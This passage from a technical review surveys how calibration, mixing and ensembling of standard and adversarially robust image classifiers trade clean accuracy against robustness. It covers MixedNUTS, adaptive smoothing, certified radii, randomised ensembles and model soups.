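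The closest recent follow-up is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them based on datasets Kumar and colleagues also used, and built ensembles from random sets of three. Fitting a temperature to each model before averaging gave lower calibration error on shifted data than fitting one afterwards, but often gave higher calibration error on ordinary data. The study supports calibrating before averaging, but it does not test whether the accuracy trade-off disappears, because its ensembles did not pair standard models with robust ones.

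For ensembles of similar models, separate temperatures seem to matter less. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that scaling members individually improved the calibration of some members but not of the ensemble. *JUCAL* (2026) instead fits one shared temperature and one factor that spreads the members' scores around their mean or draws them together. If two members favour a label by 3 and $-1$ points, its average probability is 0.61. Doubling the spread changes the scores to 5 and $-3$, which keeps their mean the same but lowers the average probability to 0.52. The spread factor thus controls how much disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. But a shared temperature cannot correct one overconfident member relative to another.

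### Reversed features and attacks

Reversed features need not be useless if one can find out that they have reversed. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses a calibrated model based on stable features to label new, unlabelled data, then relearns what the unstable features mean there. It assumes, as Kumar and colleagues do, that the two kinds of features are independent once the label is known. This makes it possible to correct for mistakes in the provisional labels. If $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the shares of the two classes that receive the right provisional label, and $q$ is the share of inputs with some unstable feature that receive label 1, then the true share is

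$$\frac{q+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1} .$$

Suppose the provisional labels are right for 75% of each class, and 30% of red digits receive label 1. The true share of red digits with label 1 is then $0.05/0.5=10\%$. Red is therefore strong evidence for label 0, whichever label it indicated in training. On a version of MNIST with misleading colours, this method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the stable features alone and 27.9% for ordinary training. It needs many unlabelled examples in which the feature has the same new relationship to the label.

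None of these experiments involves an attacker, but it is reasonable to infer that an attacked standard model resembles the reversed-feature case. The attack makes the model's score evidence against the right label, and temperatures fitted on ordinary images do not correct for that. The parallel is exact in the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues, where the attacker reverses the many weak features but not the strong one. With the earlier values of $p=0.95$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, a classifier using the weak features favours the right label by 18 points on average before the attack and the wrong label by 18 afterwards. The strong feature contributes $\ln 19$, or 2.9 points. Adding these perfectly calibrated scores gives over 99.9% clean accuracy but about 0.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

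## Mixing a standard and a robust model under attack

Adding scores fails in the toy data because scores have no upper limit, so an attacked standard model can outweigh any robust one. Averaging probabilities limits its influence. A model with a quarter of the weight can add at most 0.25 to any label's average. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, combine one standard and one robust model this way, with weight $\alpha$ on the robust member:

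$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x).$$

In the toy data, this mixed classifier can be robust but gains no accuracy. The robust classifier, which uses the strong feature, always gives its two labels probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Once its weight $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.53, it outweighs even a fully confident standard model, so the mixture always gives the same answers as the robust classifier, including the wrong ones. Below that weight, the standard model determines almost every answer. A mixture can improve on this only if the robust classifier is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

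### How confident robust models are

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 published robust models with networks of the same design trained without attacks. The robust models were less confident in their wrong answers, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the standard models were on average more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust models remained more confident when right.

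Lower confidence does not guarantee better calibration, since a model can also be underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust models were not always better calibrated on clean images. They reported a lower mean calibration error for robust models on clean CIFAR-10 images (0.19, versus 0.67 for standard models), but the 0.67 can't be an ordinary expected calibration error, because the average confidence of a model that is 95% accurate and overconfident throughout can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points. The comparison also used standard models trained without extra data, even where their robust counterparts had some.

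For a mixture, it matters more whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On clean images, confidence separated them about equally well for both kinds of model. Under PGD, it still did so for the robust models but failed for the standard ones. The robust models had no such advantage under Square, an attack that tries random changes without using gradients. Grabinski and colleagues infer that robust models partly overfit the kind of attack they were trained on.

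Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, measured the confidence margin, the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. They used two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Standard: accuracy | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong | Robust: accuracy | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong |
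|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.28% | 0.982 | 0.698 | 83.53% | 0.854 | 0.434 |
| 20-step PGD | 0.10% | 0.602 | 0.998 | 44.17% | 0.768 | 0.635 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | – | 0.986 | 40.75% | 0.774 | 0.553 |

Preserving robustness requires the robust member to have large margins on the attacked images it gets right, where its mean margin is 0.774 under AutoAttack. Gaining clean accuracy requires it to have small margins on the clean images it gets wrong, where its mean margin is 0.434. The medians are even farther apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. Its margins on the attacked images it gets wrong hardly matter, because the standard member is almost always wrong on those images too.

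While developing MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a variety of robust models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Network design may strengthen the pattern. Grabinski and colleagues tested a few robust networks with modified activation functions or downsampling layers, and these stayed confident in right answers but were much less confident in wrong ones.

### How large a margin the robust member needs

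Suppose the robust member chooses label $y$ and gives it a probability at least $m$ higher than any other label's. The most harmful thing the standard member can do is put all its probability on another label. It then contributes $1-\alpha$ to that label and nothing to $y$, while the robust member gives $y$ a lead of at least $\alpha m$. The mixture therefore keeps the answer $y$ if

$$\alpha m\ge 1-\alpha,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

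At $\alpha=0.75$, the required margin is one third. If the robust member gives cat 0.60 and dog 0.25, and the standard member gives dog 1.00, the mixture gives cat 0.45 and dog 0.44. If the robust member gives cat only 0.55, the mixture gives cat 0.41 and dog 0.44, and the attack succeeds.

The condition can hold only if $\alpha$ is at least one half, because the required margin is 1 at $\alpha=0.5$ and larger for smaller weights, and no margin can exceed 1. Relaxing the condition requires some assumption about the standard member, because an attacker may be able to make that member fully confident in the runner-up.

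The same threshold determines which clean errors the mixture can correct. If the robust member is wrong on a clean image and the standard member is certain of the right label, the mixture is right when the robust member's margin for its wrong choice over the right label is less than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. A good threshold is therefore below most of the robust member's margins on correctly classified attacked images and above most of its margins on clean errors.

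Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi varied $\alpha$ for a pair of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Around $\alpha=0.5$, accuracy under a PGD attack on the whole mixture jumped from near zero to over 30%, about two thirds of the robust member's accuracy. Clean accuracy fell slowly as $\alpha$ rose further.

They also tried averaging scores and setting the weights by how steeply the members' outputs change near the image. Averaging probabilities with a constant weight worked best for all three pairs of models they tested. In each case, the mixture halved the robust member's clean error but lost a fifth of its accuracy under PGD, which is still a substantial drop.

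### How MixedNUTS reshapes confidence

MixedNUTS reduces this cost by changing how confident each member is before mixing them. It needs no further training of either network and processes an image as follows:

1. **One-hot output.** The standard member's top label gets probability 1 and every other label gets 0, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of zero. Ordinarily this member is more confident in its wrong answers under attack than in its right answers on clean images. Making every margin 1 removes that difference.
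2. **Normalising.** The robust member's scores for the image are shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. On ImageNet, the mean and variance come from the 250 highest scores.
3. **Clamping.** MixedNUTS adds a constant $c$, usually negative, and applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that brings negative numbers close to zero.
4. **Raising to a power.** It raises the size of each result to a power $p$ and keeps the sign, which enlarges big scores and shrinks small ones.
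5. **Scaling and mixing.** It multiplies the results by $s$, converts them to probabilities with softmax, and averages them with the one-hot output.

If $\tilde z_i$ is a normalised score, steps 3 to 5 replace it with

$$s\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,|u_i|^{p},\qquad u_i=\mathrm{GELU}(\tilde z_i+c).$$

The settings chosen for CIFAR-100 were $s=0.612$, $c=-2.14$, $p=3.57$ and $\alpha=0.986$. Suppose the robust member's two highest normalised scores are 6 and 4. They become about 76 and 5, so the first label gets nearly all the probability and the margin is close to 1. If the two highest scores are instead 3.0 and 2.8, they become 0.16 and 0.05. With the other 98 scores near zero, the probabilities are almost uniform and the margin is about 0.001. The required margin at this $\alpha$ is 0.014, so the standard member determines the answer in the second case despite having 1.4% of the weight.

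To choose the settings, Bai and colleagues take 1,000 images and collect the robust member's scores on the clean ones it misclassifies. They also attack this member with a version of AutoAttack that records the lowest margin it finds, and collect the member's scores on the attacked images it still classifies correctly. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, they then find the margin $q$ that 98.5% of those attacked images reach, or 99% on ImageNet. Setting $\alpha=1/(1+q)$ makes $q$ the required margin. They choose the combination that leaves the fewest clean errors with margins above $q$. The attack takes about an hour on one GPU for CIFAR-100, and the grid search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

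Even with the best CIFAR-100 settings, half of the robust member's clean errors had margins too large for the standard member to correct. To save time, the search for these settings uses attacks on the robust member before it is reshaped. When Bai and colleagues attacked the reshaped model instead, the share of clean errors that the standard member could not correct rose to two thirds. The search results are therefore somewhat optimistic, but the team measured the final accuracies with separate attacks on the whole mixture.

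MixedNUTS adjusts confidence to make the mixture perform well, whereas Kumar and colleagues calibrate in the usual sense, adjusting confidence to match accuracy. A standard member that is always 100% confident but only 91% accurate is miscalibrated in that sense. Kumar and colleagues used no shifted data, but someone who knows the attack radius can generate attacked images and tune on them.

The power and scale seem to matter most. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a plain mixture had 77.6% clean accuracy and 39.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. Using GELU without tuning $s$, $p$ and $c$ gave only 77.9% and 40.4%. Removing the clamp from the search raised the share of clean errors out of reach only from 50.0% to 50.4%, because a higher power compensated. Replacing the one-hot output with the standard member's ordinary probabilities also made little difference, lowering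 robust accuracy by 0.3 points, or three images, at the same clean accuracy.

### Gains on three datasets

The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. The attacks on MixedNUTS are versions of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture.

| Dataset | Standard member | Robust member | MixedNUTS | Extra computation over robust member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50 / 0 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 | 25% |
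| CIFAR-100 | 91.38 / 0 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 | 39% |
| ImageNet | 86.18 / 0 | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 | 101% |

MixedNUTS closes about half of the clean-accuracy gap between its standard and robust members on CIFAR-100, and a little over a third on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it gains nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it loses. The ratio is 2.4 on ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, where the robust member is already accurate. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 1.5 points higher clean accuracy than Bartoldson and colleagues' later single network, but 4 points lower robust accuracy. One could also use that network as the robust member of a new mixture.

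Bai and colleagues tuned the settings on images from the test sets, but four parameters leave little room for overfitting. On CIFAR-100, clean and robust accuracy were 83.1% and 41.8% on images not used for tuning, and 82.8% and 41.6% on those used. On ImageNet, they were slightly lower on the unused images, at 81.2% and 57.9%, than on the tuning images, at 82.6% and 60.8%.

The standard members were pretrained on larger datasets than the robust ones, which probably explains part of the gain. In a more even comparison on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, both members were networks of the same size trained with TRADES, one with no weight on robustness and the other with a weight of 6. MixedNUTS had a better trade-off than either a plain mixture of the same two members or single TRADES networks trained with intermediate weights.

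A mixture has two networks, so Bai and colleagues also trained a larger TRADES network with as many parameters and as much computation as the mixture. It did no better than the original TRADES network. They suggest the training schedule did not suit the larger size. A larger network is therefore not automatically better, but one with its own tuning and more training images might be. Gowal and colleagues' networks also gained little from size without extra images.

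A single network with better adversarial training can match a plain mixture. Bai and colleagues tested a method that gives each training image its own attack radius, and the resulting network had 89.2% clean accuracy and 53.7% accuracy under PGD. A plain TRADES mixture could reach the same accuracies, but it was more flexible, because changing $\alpha$ moved it to about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under PGD without retraining.

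The extra computation depends on the relative sizes of the two members. The increase on CIFAR-10 is only 25% because the robust member needs four times as much computation as the standard one. On ImageNet the members are about the same size, so MixedNUTS doubles the computation for each image.

### Are the attacks strong enough?

A one-hot output seriously hinders gradient attacks because it stays constant until the top label changes. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no information about how to fool the standard member. Flat parts of the clamping function can also block the robust member's gradient. A small drop in accuracy under an ordinary attack would then be weak evidence of robustness.

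*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examined models that appeared robust because they were extremely overconfident or underconfident. Applying ordinary temperature scaling before the attack sharply lowered the robust accuracy of overconfident models. Underconfident models were harder to expose this way.

Bai and colleagues address this problem by giving the attacker a smooth substitute for the mixture. The substitute uses the standard model's ordinary probabilities and takes 90% of the robust model's contribution from that model's probabilities before reshaping. The attack follows the substitute's gradients but succeeds only if it fools the real MixedNUTS classifier. On CIFAR-100, bypassing the reshaping lowered measured accuracy from 42.97% to 41.80%. The gradient-free Square attack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed without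 the bypass, but none that they had missed with it.

In a second version, the attack used the real classifier's outputs to compute the loss and used the substitute only for gradients. The measured accuracies were at most 0.4 points higher on the three datasets. These similar results make a large hidden weakness less likely, although both versions rely on the same substitute.

The margin condition implies that if the robust member is right throughout the ball, an attack can fool the mixture only by reducing that member's margin below the threshold. Attacking that margin alone is therefore another way to check for weaknesses, and it doesn't need gradients from the one-hot output. Bai and colleagues chose settings meant to keep 98.5% of the robust member's accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet. Attacks on the full mixture left about 98% of that accuracy on each dataset, slightly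 below the targets.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that combines two classifiers within one network. The method uses an ordinary classifier to group images by predicted label, then classifies each image by its distance from a prototype, a typical set of features for a label. A version that relied only on these changing prototypes appeared robust, but this was an artefact of using the ordinary classifier's top label. The final method mixes two kinds of prototypes and has its own test for genuine robustness. The earlier version's result supports using specially adapted attacks to test any defence that relies on hard label choices, though it does not show that MixedNUTS is fragile.

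Some independent evidence also supports mixing in general. Bai and colleagues report that other researchers used their OODRobustBench benchmark to test an earlier mixed classifier against attacks that differed from those used in training. The mixture was more accurate than its robust member on clean images and more robust to these unfamiliar attacks.

### Choosing a weight for each image

No fixed $\alpha$ is best for every image. The standard member is usually better on clean images, and the robust member is usually better on images attacked to fool the mixture. But if an attack targets only the robust member, the standard member often still classifies the image correctly. Adaptive smoothing therefore trains a third network, the mixing network, to set $\alpha$ for each image.

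Bai and colleagues prove that, if the balls around images of different classes do not overlap, some rule for choosing $\alpha$ makes the mixture right whenever either member is right. Their rule uses the standard member where it is right and the robust member elsewhere. Applying it requires knowing the correct label, and the theorem does not show how to learn the rule.

The mixing network is based on a ResNet-18 and takes intermediate features from both members, whose parameters stay fixed. It trains on clean and attacked images, including images attacked to make it output a low $\alpha$. Training only for correct answers from the mixture would make it rely too much on the robust member, whose accuracy under attack can be much higher on training images than on test images (93.0% versus 45.6% in one case). The loss therefore also trains the network to identify which member to favour.

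The mixing network in effect detects attacks, and earlier research showed that attackers can fool a classifier and its detector together, so the strength of the training attacks matters a great deal. The table shows CIFAR-100 results for a robust member with 69.17% clean accuracy, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. In the "hidden" setting, the attacker has no gradients from the mixing network.

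| Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD, mixing network hidden | PGD, mixing network visible | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| PGD, visible | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

Against the hidden-network attack, the first mixture seems to gain almost 15 points of clean accuracy with practically no loss of robust accuracy. But AutoAttack reduces its robust accuracy to 23.5%, more than 13 points below the robust member's. Training against stronger attacks cuts that loss to 4 points and still gains nearly 12 points of clean accuracy. An attack aimed at lowering $\alpha$ reduces robust accuracy only slightly further, to 32.8%.

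Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each image helps. With clean accuracy fixed at about 90% on CIFAR-10, a constant weight gave 52.6% accuracy under PGD, and the best mixing network gave 55.7%. With the same CIFAR-100 members as MixedNUTS, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy, 2.1 points higher than MixedNUTS, and 38.72% robust accuracy, 3.1 points lower. MixedNUTS also avoids training and running a third network.

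### Certified radii for a mixture

If the robust model is certified, a mixture with a fixed $\alpha$ can be certified too, as long as the robust model's guarantee covers its margin as well as its predicted label. Bai and colleagues derive two formulas for the certified radius. Both assume that $\alpha$ is at least one half and use $p_y$, the robust model's probability for its predicted label on the original image.

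Theorem 4 applies to any robust member whose probabilities have known Lipschitz constants. If $L_i$ is the constant for label $i$, the mixture's answer cannot change within

$$r=\min_{i\ne y}\frac{p_y-p_i-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}{L_y+L_i}.$$

This is the usual Lipschitz certificate with the required margin subtracted from the lead. It holds in whichever norm the constants use.

Theorem 5 covers a smoothed robust member whose probabilities are averages over noisy copies. If $p_2$ is the probability of its second choice, the certified l2 radius is

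$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha p_y)-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha p_2+1-\alpha)\right).$$

At $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary smoothing formula with a runner-up. Neither theorem assumes anything about the standard member, so neither can certify an image that the robust member misclassifies, even if the mixture classifies it correctly. Mixing therefore can't raise the certified accuracy of a given robust member. It can only help indirectly, by recovering clean accuracy so that one can use a more robust member.

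Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi tested this indirect route on CIFAR-10. They mixed a standard model of 97.25% clean accuracy with a heavily smoothed one, and chose $\alpha$ so that the mixture had the same clean accuracy as a single model smoothed with less noise. With the radii from Theorem 4, the mixture certified more images than the single model at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the larger radii from Theorem 5, the single model certified more images. The later paper on adaptive smoothing repeated the experiment using a stronger standard model, with the same result.

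The theorems give different rankings because Theorem 4 greatly underestimates the radius a lightly smoothed model can certify. A smoothed model's probabilities have a Lipschitz constant of about $0.8/\sigma$, so Theorem 4 cannot certify a radius above $0.63\sigma$, even without mixing. Suppose the single model has $\sigma=0.5$ and the mixture uses $\sigma=1$ with $\alpha=0.75$. Under Theorem 4, the largest radii are 0.31 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixture. Under ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies, the single model can reach about 1.6, while Theorem 5 limits the mixture to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, or 0.67.

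Mixing greatly shrinks the largest certificates of smoothed members, because these depend on probabilities very close to 1 and multiplying by $\alpha$ lowers those probabilities. If $p_y=0.9$, $p_2=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the radius is 1.28 without mixing and 0.45 at $\alpha=0.75$. Near the edge of the original certified ball, the smoothed model may still be right, but its margin can be too small to outweigh a wrong standard member.

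Bai and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz models are better suited to mixing, but the curves they cite come from smoothed models certified with the looser Theorem 4. They did not test a network trained with a Lipschitz constraint. The margin condition gives some reason to expect a smaller loss of certified radius for such a network. Suppose it has two labels, a score gap of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 for its score vector, which certifies an l2 radius of 2.12. At $\alpha=0.75$, the mixture needs a probability margin of one third, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The certified radius falls to $(3-0.69)/\sqrt2=1.63$, a loss of less than a quarter.

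Halving the network's temperature would raise that radius to 1.88, because a smaller score gap would then give the required margin. It would also make the network more confident in its errors on clean inputs, so the standard member could correct fewer of them.

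## Ensembles of adversarially trained models with different targets

An attacker can fool a standard member on almost any input, so in a mixture the robust member has to outweigh it. Every member could instead be trained to be somewhat robust, though less robust than the ensemble needs to be. Members trained against small perturbations keep more clean accuracy, and their average may be harder to fool than any one of them.

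### Small training radii and larger attacks

Saligrama and Leclerc (2020), in *Revisiting Ensembles in an Adversarial Context*, tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks and l2 radii. They trained eight networks from different random initializations, each with PGD at radius 0.22, and averaged their probabilities equally. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean inputs and under PGD at three radii.

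| Model | Clean | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.64 | 13.50 | 2.57 | 0.44 |
| One model trained at 0.22 | 92.86 | 81.24 | 71.71 | 59.47 |
| One model trained at 0.5 | 88.30 | 81.31 | 78.11 | 68.73 |
| Eight models trained at 0.22 | 93.95 | 83.95 | 78.92 | 68.79 |
| Eight models trained at 0.5 | 89.36 | – | – | 73.08 |

At radius 0.5, the ensemble of eight small-radius models is as robust as one model trained at 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 5.7 points higher. Most of that gain comes from the smaller training radius, since a single model trained at 0.22 gets 4.6 of those points. Averaging mainly improves robustness, adding 9.3 points at radius 0.5.

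An ensemble of eight also needs eight times the computation of a single model, so an ensemble of eight models trained at radius 0.5 is a fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, the small-radius ensemble has 4.6 points higher clean accuracy and 4.3 points lower robust accuracy. Averaging models improves both accuracies for a given training radius, but a smaller radius still raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy.

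The pattern held at other radii. An ensemble of eight models trained at 0.3 matched a single model trained at 0.67, and eight trained at 0.4 matched one trained at 0.75. The first few members help the most. For models trained at 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 68.7% with one model to 72.5% with four, but only to 73.4% with sixteen.

The attacks correctly targeted the whole ensemble, but the workshop slides of Saligrama and Leclerc show that PGD took only seven steps and that they left other attacks to future work. They also reported the best configurations from five runs. A stronger attack could easily break the near-exact tie in robust accuracy at 0.5, though it would not affect the gain in clean accuracy.

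Saligrama and Leclerc support the method with an inequality. For $K$ members $f_k$ and a convex loss,

$$\max_{\delta} L\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k f_k(x+\delta),y\Big)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_k\max_{\delta}L\big(f_k(x+\delta),y\big).$$

On the left, the attacker needs one change $\delta$ that works against all the members together, while on the right it may choose a different change for each member.

The inequality applies to loss, and an ensemble can still be less accurate than its members. Suppose there are two labels and three members, and the attacker can fool exactly one member on each image, a different one for each third of the images. Each member then has 67% robust accuracy. If the fooled member gives the right label a probability of 0.01 and the other two give it 0.55, the average is 0.37, so the ensemble misclassifies every image. Yet its loss is 0.99, while the members' mean loss is 1.93.

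Saligrama and Leclerc also combined networks trained at different radii. They joined the last-layer features of one network trained at radius 0.4 and another at 0.05, then retrained only the final layer on attacks of radius 0.4. This composite had 91.4% clean accuracy and 68.0% robust accuracy at radius 0.5. Averaging it with a second composite, at weights of 90% and 10%, raised these to 91.6% and 70.0%. The averaged pair is 2.3 points less accurate on clean images than the eight small-radius models but 1.2 points more robust, and it uses half as many networks.

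### Attacks that transfer between members

Averaging the predictions of several models offers little protection if the same change to an input fools most of them. This often happens with standard networks because they learn many of the same fragile features. In Saligrama and Leclerc's slides, an ensemble of standard models had 94% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at radius 0.5.

Several training methods are therefore designed to make members fail in different ways. ADP (Pang and colleagues, 2019) encourages members to distribute their probability differently among the wrong labels. *TRS* (2021) adds a penalty for every pair of members, which discourages similar loss gradients and encourages smoother models. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) alters images to exploit one member's fragile features and trains the other members to label those images correctly.

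DVERGE greatly reduced the transfer of attacks between members in ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. At an l-infinity radius of about 8/255, only 3% to 6% of the successful attacks on one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. But DVERGE alone resisted poorly when an attacker knew the whole ensemble and attacked it directly. Combining it with adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone, but less robustness to direct attacks with large perturbations. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning varied fragile features uses some of the networks' limited capacity, leaving less for robust features.

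In *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, Deng and Mu (2023) tested these methods with AutoAttack, using eight ResNet-20 networks and an l-infinity radius of 8/255. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent. In the "highest" column, each label's score is the highest probability that any member gives it, rather than the average.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-100, average |
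|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 83.2 / 9.1 | 82.7 / 7.7 | 58.2 / 6.3 |
| ADP | 82.1 / 35.5 | 80.1 / 27.7 | 60.5 / 17.4 |
| DVERGE | 85.1 / 39.2 | 84.9 / 35.2 | 63.1 / 17.3 |
| ADP with iGAT | 85.0 / 40.4 | 80.7 / 29.8 | 60.2 / 17.9 |

DVERGE alone resists direct attacks poorly, so its figures probably come from the version with adversarial training. iGAT, Deng and Mu's own addition, attacks the whole ensemble during training and usually gives each attacked image to a member that already handles it relatively well. *Learning from Peers* (2025) likewise trains members on attacks against their averaged output.

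Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, trained a single ResNet-20 that had 76.0% clean accuracy and 42.4% robust accuracy under their own attack. The DVERGE ensemble's clean accuracy is 9 points higher and its robust accuracy is 3 points lower, and it takes eight times the computation. The attacks and training recipes differ, but diversity seems to have helped clean accuracy more than robustness.

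Taking the highest probability did worse than averaging in all these cases. Deng and Mu attribute this to the greater statistical stability of averages. Overconfidence is another plausible reason, because one confidently wrong member can decide the answer. Deng and Mu also tested SoE, which uses only the most confident member for each image. It reached 82.2% clean and 32.7% robust accuracy with the averaging rule.

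### Choosing one member at random

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each query and returns its answer, so each query runs only one network. The argument for it comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two members on an image, but no single change fools both. If the attacker must choose the change before the draw, picking a member at random gives the right answer half the time, while either member used alone would always be wrong.

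Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that randomised classifiers can be more robust than any deterministic one against attackers who don't randomise. They also proposed BAT, a method that first trains a robust network and then trains a second one on attacks against the first. Meunier and colleagues (2021) extended the case for randomisation to attackers with any strategy.

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the usual test had overstated BAT's robustness. They trained pairs of networks with BAT and measured their accuracy under both the earlier attack and a new one. The l-infinity radius was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

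| Dataset, network | Single robust model | BAT pair, earlier attack | BAT pair, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under the new attack, an apparent gain of 15 points on the first row becomes a loss of 5. The earlier attack followed the gradient of the members' average loss. When the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel out, and the attack may fool neither member even though a change that fools either one exists. The new attack considers the members one at a time. It also lowered the measured accuracy of randomised ensembles built from other methods, from 43.4% to 14.9% with three DVERGE members.

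The second BAT network had 0% accuracy under attacks aimed at it, so an attacker could succeed whenever that network was drawn. Ensembles of independently trained robust networks were more robust, but an ensemble of eight gained less than 3 points over a single network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two members helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' error rates under attack, and let $q$ be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both with the same change. Randomising beats the better member exactly when

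$$q>|\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

The best choice is then to draw each member half the time, for an error of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)/2$. With error rates of 50% and 56% and a $q$ of 10%, the ensemble's error is 48%. If the second member always fails under attack, as in BAT, and the first has 46% robust accuracy, $q$ must exceed 46% for the ensemble to have a lower error than the first member alone. This is hard to achieve because the attacker can fool the first member on only 54% of inputs, and many of those attacks will also fool the second.

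With more members, sorted from the lowest error $\eta_1$ to the highest $\eta_M$, no random choice among them can have an error below the smallest value of $\eta_k/k$. Four members with 50% error each could therefore reach 12.5% at best. A random choice also never does worse than the worst member, but averaging can, as the example with three members shows.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used this analysis to develop BARRE, which trains members one after another on attacks against the current randomised ensemble. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at l-infinity 8/255 under a version of their attack. The earlier method MRBoost also trains members one after another but averages their raw scores.

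| Ensemble | Clean | Robust | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.0% | 48.7% | 1× |
| Four independent networks, random choice | 81.0% | 51.4% | 1× |
| Four BARRE networks, random choice | 83.5% | 52.1% | 1× |
| Four MRBoost networks, averaged | 85.1% | 52.2% | 4× |

Choosing a member at random therefore improves robustness, but only by about 3 points, far from the theoretical limit. The resulting clean accuracy is the average of the members' clean accuracies, weighted by how often each is drawn. Random choice cannot use the other members' answers to correct one member's mistake, which may be why the averaged ensemble has higher clean accuracy.

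### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

Researchers have also averaged the parameters of robust networks, as others did with CLIP and its fine-tuned copy. The simplest version averages one network's parameters over the course of training. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), this approximates an ensemble and improves the robustness of adversarially trained networks. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) confirms the benefit but notes that the averaged network still overfits late in training.

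Parameters from separate training runs usually don't correspond, so averaging them can produce a useless network. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, avoided this by starting from one robust network and briefly fine-tuning copies against attacks in other norms. A soup is a weighted average of such copies. With $\theta_\infty$ for the parameters trained in the l-infinity norm and $\theta_{\infty\to1}$ for the copy fine-tuned in the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, a two-model soup is

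$$\theta=w\,\theta_\infty+(1-w)\,\theta_{\infty\to1}.$$

Lowering $w$ from 1 to 0 gradually exchanged l-infinity robustness for l1 robustness on CIFAR-10. For more similar norms, such as l2 and l-infinity, some intermediate soups were more robust to attacks in one norm than the network trained for that norm. But the best soup classified only 42.0% of images correctly under all three types of attack, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three norms together. However, one can change the soup's balance between norms without retraining.

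Interpolation has a similar effect on clean accuracy. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a robust vision transformer on ordinary images, and giving that copy more weight raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) reports that averaging a small set of clean and robust parameters gives a range of trade-offs close to that from averaging outputs, with half the computation of running both versions.

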